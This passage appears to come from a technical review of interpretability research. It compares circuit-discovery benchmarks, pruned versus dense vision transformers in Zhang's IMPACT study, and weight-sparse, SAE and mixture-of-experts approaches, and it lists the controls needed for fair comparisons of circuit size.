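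*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared a wider range of methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each circuit-finding method ranked the model's connections, and the researchers measured the faithfulness of circuits that kept between 0.1% and 100% of them. The main score is the area between the resulting curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. If faithfulness rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 10% of the connections and stayed there, the score would be 0.05. Random rankings scored about 0.7, and the best methods scored below 0.1 on most tasks.

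A second score, the area under the curve, rewards a circuit for favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does, whereas the main score penalises this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same four models, in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team's entry was especially strong on the main score, while a different team had the best results on the second.

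Both scores compare a circuit only with the model it came from. Each connection in this benchmark links two whole components, such as attention heads, so two models with the same layers and heads have the same number of connections, even if 99.9% of the weights in one are zero.

The other half of the benchmark tests how well each method finds the part of a model's activations that represents a given feature, such as the carry in "17+25=". If an experimenter replaces only that part with its value from "30+47=", where nothing is carried, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32. A method that learns its own directions using labelled examples did best overall, and SAE latents did no better than the plain coordinates of the residual stream.

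For the answer to easy science questions in Gemma-2-2B, swaps had the expected effect 82% of the time with coordinates and 70% with latents, averaged over layers. For the carry in addition, the figures were 33% and 32%. A swap can involve many coordinates at once, so these results don't show that single coordinates have clear meanings.

### One vision model at five levels

Zhang's IMPACT evaluation compares models instead of tools. The main model is DeiT-III, a vision transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned the trained model to 70% and 90% sparsity, mostly with Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 whose input is usually around 0.1 scores 0.05, so it is removed before a weight of 0.1 whose input is usually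 around 2, which scores 0.2.

Pruning damages the model, so Zhang trained the pruned versions further, either on labelled images or to imitate the original model's outputs. Further training changes a network on its own, so Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same training on labels as a control. The original model classified 83.7% of test images correctly and the control 81.6%. The pruned models trained on labels reached 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%, and the table shows their scores on each level.

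| Level | Measure | Simpler if | Dense | Control | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap | Higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | Separation of classes | Higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| SAE latents | Separation of classes | Higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Class circuits | Share of all nodes | Lower | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
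| Attribution maps | Gain over a random order | Higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap is the average normalised cut of networks with shuffled weights minus the cut of the real network, so a larger gap means the real network splits more cleanly relative to chance. Zhang used twelve groups, so dividing the gap by twelve gives the average difference in the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group. This difference grew from about 2 percentage points in the dense model to 9 in the 90% pruned one. Much of the added structure comes from which weights were removed. Shuffling only the surviving weights among their existing positions gave smaller gaps, 0.33 at 70% sparsity and 0.48 at 90%.

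For neurons and SAE latents, the score is the probability that a unit's activation correctly distinguishes a random image of a class from a random image of another class, so 0.5 is chance. The 70% pruned model's neurons scored 0.791, compared with 0.853 for the dense model's. But the control scored 0.773, so the further training caused the drop and pruning recovered a little of it. Pruning didn't help in a related model, DeiT-B, where it lowered the score relative to the control.

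SAE latents scored below neurons in every model, but the comparison isn't a fair test of SAEs because Zhang chose neurons by their estimated effect on the class and latents by how active they were on images of that class. The SAE also explained less of the variance in the pruned model (94.1%) than in the dense model (99.3%), so some of the drop in the latents' score from 0.687 to 0.661 could come from the SAE's worse fit.

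An attribution map ranks an image's pixels by their estimated importance to the model's prediction. Zhang deleted pixels in that order and measured how quickly the model lost confidence, where a faster loss normally indicates a better map. The pruned models lost confidence faster, but they also did so when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, because they were more fragile. At 90% sparsity, the maps did almost no better than random order.

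### Making the class circuits comparable

A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image belongs to one class when every other node is fixed at its average. Zhang searched for circuits for 100 classes by learning masks over 74,160 nodes, much as Gao and colleagues did, but changed the search to avoid two problems that Drori had found.

One change was to fit each circuit to the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. When images of one class were labeled as an unrelated class, a search using those labels still found circuits that were 92.9% accurate on new images. Drori's search similarly found circuits for a nonsense task.

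The other change was the LayerNorm clamp, which stops LayerNorm from amplifying the few nodes left in a circuit. The clamp divides by the full model's divisor or the circuit's own, whichever is larger. Drori's fix always used the full model's divisor, which made the search unstable in the vision model. Activations in a circuit sometimes grew much larger than the full model's and overflowed, and nine circuits ended up with no nodes.

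Zhang then trimmed the circuits so that, for each class, every circuit matched the decisions of its own model equally well. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a heavily pruned model assigns only 20 of 100 images to a class, a circuit that always answers "no" would agree with it 80% of the time. But chance agreement is also 80%, so κ is 0.

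At equal κ, dense circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. The circuits of the four models pruned with Wanda were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference was above zero. In a separate comparison that included the control, further training alone added 0.24 points and pruning added another 0.58. Circuits for different classes didn't become more separate. Nodes that appeared in at least 90% of a model's class circuits made up at least as large a share of the average circuit as before.

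The pruned circuits look far simpler by weight count mainly because pruning leaves fewer weights in the whole model. They contain about a third as many weights as dense circuits at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. These reductions are close to what pruning alone would produce, since it leaves 30% of the model's weights in the first case and 10% in the second. The circuits' share of the remaining weights rose slightly, from 22.8% without pruning to 24.2% at 70% sparsity and 24.9% at 90%.

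The clamp affects the comparison. On 20 of the classes, Zhang measured circuits in the pruned models trained to imitate the original. With the clamp, these circuits were 0.77 points larger than dense circuits at 70% sparsity and 0.29 points larger at 90%. Without it, they were 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller, although neither decrease was statistically clear.

The order of the images in the search mattered too. On the same 20 classes, presenting the images one class at a time gave a difference of 6.1 points at 90% sparsity, compared with 1.5 points when they were shuffled. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but no setting that Zhang tried gave a clear decrease.

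Zhang tested whether the dense circuits contain what each class depends on by pruning the dense model to 70% without further training, then restoring some of the removed weights for one class at a time. Restoring weights inside the class's own dense circuit, about 4% of the weights in the model's layers, undid 93% of the damage across all classes, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. In a stricter comparison, restoring control weights from the same layers with similar pruning scores undid only 8%. American alligator was the most damaged class, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after restoration.

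This is stronger evidence than a low loss in the original search, because the search never involved the pruned model. But it supports only the dense model's circuits. Zhang didn't run an equivalent test on the pruned models' circuits.

### Why the language-model result still stands

Gao and colleagues found a 16-fold reduction in edges in weight-sparse language models. Zhang's result doesn't refute that finding, because Zhang counted something different, in models that became sparse in a different way.

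The language-model study counted edges, each a single nonzero weight, while the main comparison of vision models counted nodes. When Zhang counted weights, the pruned vision models also had much smaller circuits. Node counts for the language models would allow a closer comparison. In the node counts available for Drori's story models, the weight-sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one in most cases, although the models weren't closely matched.

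The language models also had a limit on nonzero weights for most of training, so their computation could adapt to it. The vision model had already learned its task with dense weights. After pruning, it was trained for only two more passes through the images, with the removed weights fixed at zero. Zhang suggests that this difference explains why only sparse training gives simpler circuits, and proposes testing this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. The amount of sparsity could also matter, since the most heavily pruned vision model kept 1 weight in 10, compared with about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest language models.

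The vision study shows that a network with fewer or more modular weights does not necessarily make its decisions in a simpler way.

### What a fair comparison has to match

A less capable model can have a smaller circuit because it does less. Suppose one model makes a verb agree with its subject, while another uses the number of the nearest noun. Both choose the correct verb form after "The parents", but only the first does after "The athlete that the managers like". The second may well have the smaller circuit, so a test with only easy prompts would favour the worse model. Researchers need to match the models on overall loss and on the task, including its harder cases, or compare circuit sizes over a range of losses.

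Comparing models of equal capability does not account for the compute used to train them. Weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense model to the same loss. At equal compute, the dense model would be far more capable, and the sparse one might fail the task and have no circuit to compare.

The total should also include the training of any model a method starts from. Rewriting GPT-2 in sparse factors used far less text than training a sparse model from scratch, but its total could be larger once GPT-2's original training is included.

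When a method involves extra training, a fair comparison needs a control such as the finetuned dense model in IMPACT. Without that control, pruning would have seemed to make neurons worse. Extra training also complicates comparisons with mixture-of-experts models, since MoE-X was no longer ahead on chess when it didn't start from trained dense weights.

When a score depends on the best match, a method with more candidate units has an advantage. Suppose one method provides 4,096 units with an average score of 0.21, and another provides 16,384 units with an average of 0.20. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best unit will typically score about 0.39 in the first set and 0.40 in the second, so the second method gets the higher score even though its average unit is worse. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the same number of units from each method,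 or by scoring random units. They should also choose the best unit on one set of data and score it on another.

The smaller of two circuits by node count can be the larger by edge count. For example, a dense circuit in which each of 10 neurons connects to each of 10 others has 20 nodes and 100 edges. A sparse circuit with 30 neurons in each of two layers, where each neuron in the first layer connects to two in the second, has 60 nodes and 60 edges. A study should report both counts, along with the share of the model's nonzero weights that the circuit contains.

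Circuits also need to be equally faithful for their sizes to be compared, because a search can always make a circuit smaller by letting it match the model less well. The measure of faithfulness can change the result. The circuits of Zhang's 90% pruned models were 0.7–0.8 points larger than dense circuits when matched by κ and 0.5–1.0 points smaller when matched by raw agreement, though again the decrease wasn't statistically clear.

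SAE circuits are also harder to compare because of the error term, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If an SAE reconstructed nothing, its error term would contain the whole activation, and a circuit with only that node would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. A fair comparison therefore has to include how much of the circuit's effect passes through the error terms. For comparisons between SAEs, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend matching the average number of active latents, the training data and how the reconstruction is put back into the model.

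Comparing with a random baseline can also reverse a result. Suppose the neurons of model A score 0.80 for readability and those of model B score 0.75, but random rotations of the same activations score 0.78 in A and 0.55 in B. Then B's neurons are much more readable than random directions in its activation space, while A's are only slightly more readable. The right baseline is shuffled weights for claims about modules, random directions and untrained networks for claims about SAE latents, and random circuits or nonsense tasks for claims about circuits.

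### The direct comparisons side by side

None of the main comparisons between these approaches meets all of the conditions above. Only two, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Mankash and colleagues, compare a built-in design with an SAE. The others compare a built-in design with a dense model, or compare different units or replacements for the same model.

| Study and models | Task | Measure | Matched | Result | Main weakness |
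|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: weight-sparse and dense language models | Python completion | Edges per circuit | Overall loss and task loss | 16 times fewer in sparse models | Missing weights alone lower the count |
| Drori: weight-sparse and dense story models | Pronouns and punctuation | Nodes per circuit | Task loss | Fewer in sparse models in most cases | Some circuits did not match the model's mechanism |
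| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim: weight-sparse and dense story models | Story text | Weights with a simple rule | Training text | 9.6% in the sparse model, 1.5% in the dense one | Single weights in a dense model have little effect |
| Nainani: digit classifiers with spatial, L1 or no penalty | Closed loops in digits | Gap between circuit and model outputs | Circuit search | 1.27, 2.34 and 8.94 | One network per method |
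| Golechha and colleagues: convolutional networks with and without training for clusters | Image classes | Circuit size and cluster specialisation | Task | Smaller circuits, but clusters no more specialised | Missing weights alone shrink the circuits |
| Zhang: pruned and dense vision transformers | 100 image classes | Nodes per circuit | Agreement with each circuit's own model | 0.57–0.84 points more in pruned models | Sparse only after training |
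| Yang and colleagues: MoE-X and dense model | Chess | Board reconstruction | Neurons run per token | 0.840 for MoE-X, 0.608 for dense | MoE-X has four times as many candidate neurons |
| Yang and colleagues: small MoE-X and an SAE on a small dense model | Web text | Quality of descriptions | Number of units scored | About equal | MoE-X uses more parameters per token |
| Herbst and colleagues: released expert and dense models | 58 concepts | Accuracy of small classifiers | Neurons per classifier | Higher for expert models | The router has already filtered the tokens |
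| Mankash and colleagues: wide-expert coordinates and an SAE on a dense model | Science text and code | Specificity of descriptions | Compute per token of the two language models | 0.523 and 0.489, not clearly different | Little training data for the SAE |
| Arora and colleagues: neurons and SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B | Verb agreement | Circuit size at equal faithfulness | Model, prompts and ranking method | No SAE advantage with the better ranking method | Covers only MLPs |
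| Li and Subramani: neurons and SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B | Six tasks | Specificity of circuits | Model and tasks | 29.7% and 28.3% | One model and one set of SAEs |
| Mueller and colleagues: residual coordinates and SAE latents in two models | Science questions and arithmetic | Success of swaps | Model and selection method | Latents no better | Scores sets of units, not single ones |
| *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*: sparse factors and transcoders for one GPT-2 matrix | Four text tasks | Connections per circuit | Loss to within 0.001 | Fewer with sparse factors | Only the sparse factors had a limit on connections |
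| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*: weight subcomponents and transcoders | Text prediction | Loss at equal sparsity | Active parts, then training objectives as well | Subcomponents lead only when the objectives differ | One small model |
| Oldfield and colleagues: Mixture of Decoders and transcoders in four models | Text prediction | Loss at equal sparsity | Parameters | Better with Mixture of Decoders | One active sublayer does more than one active latent |
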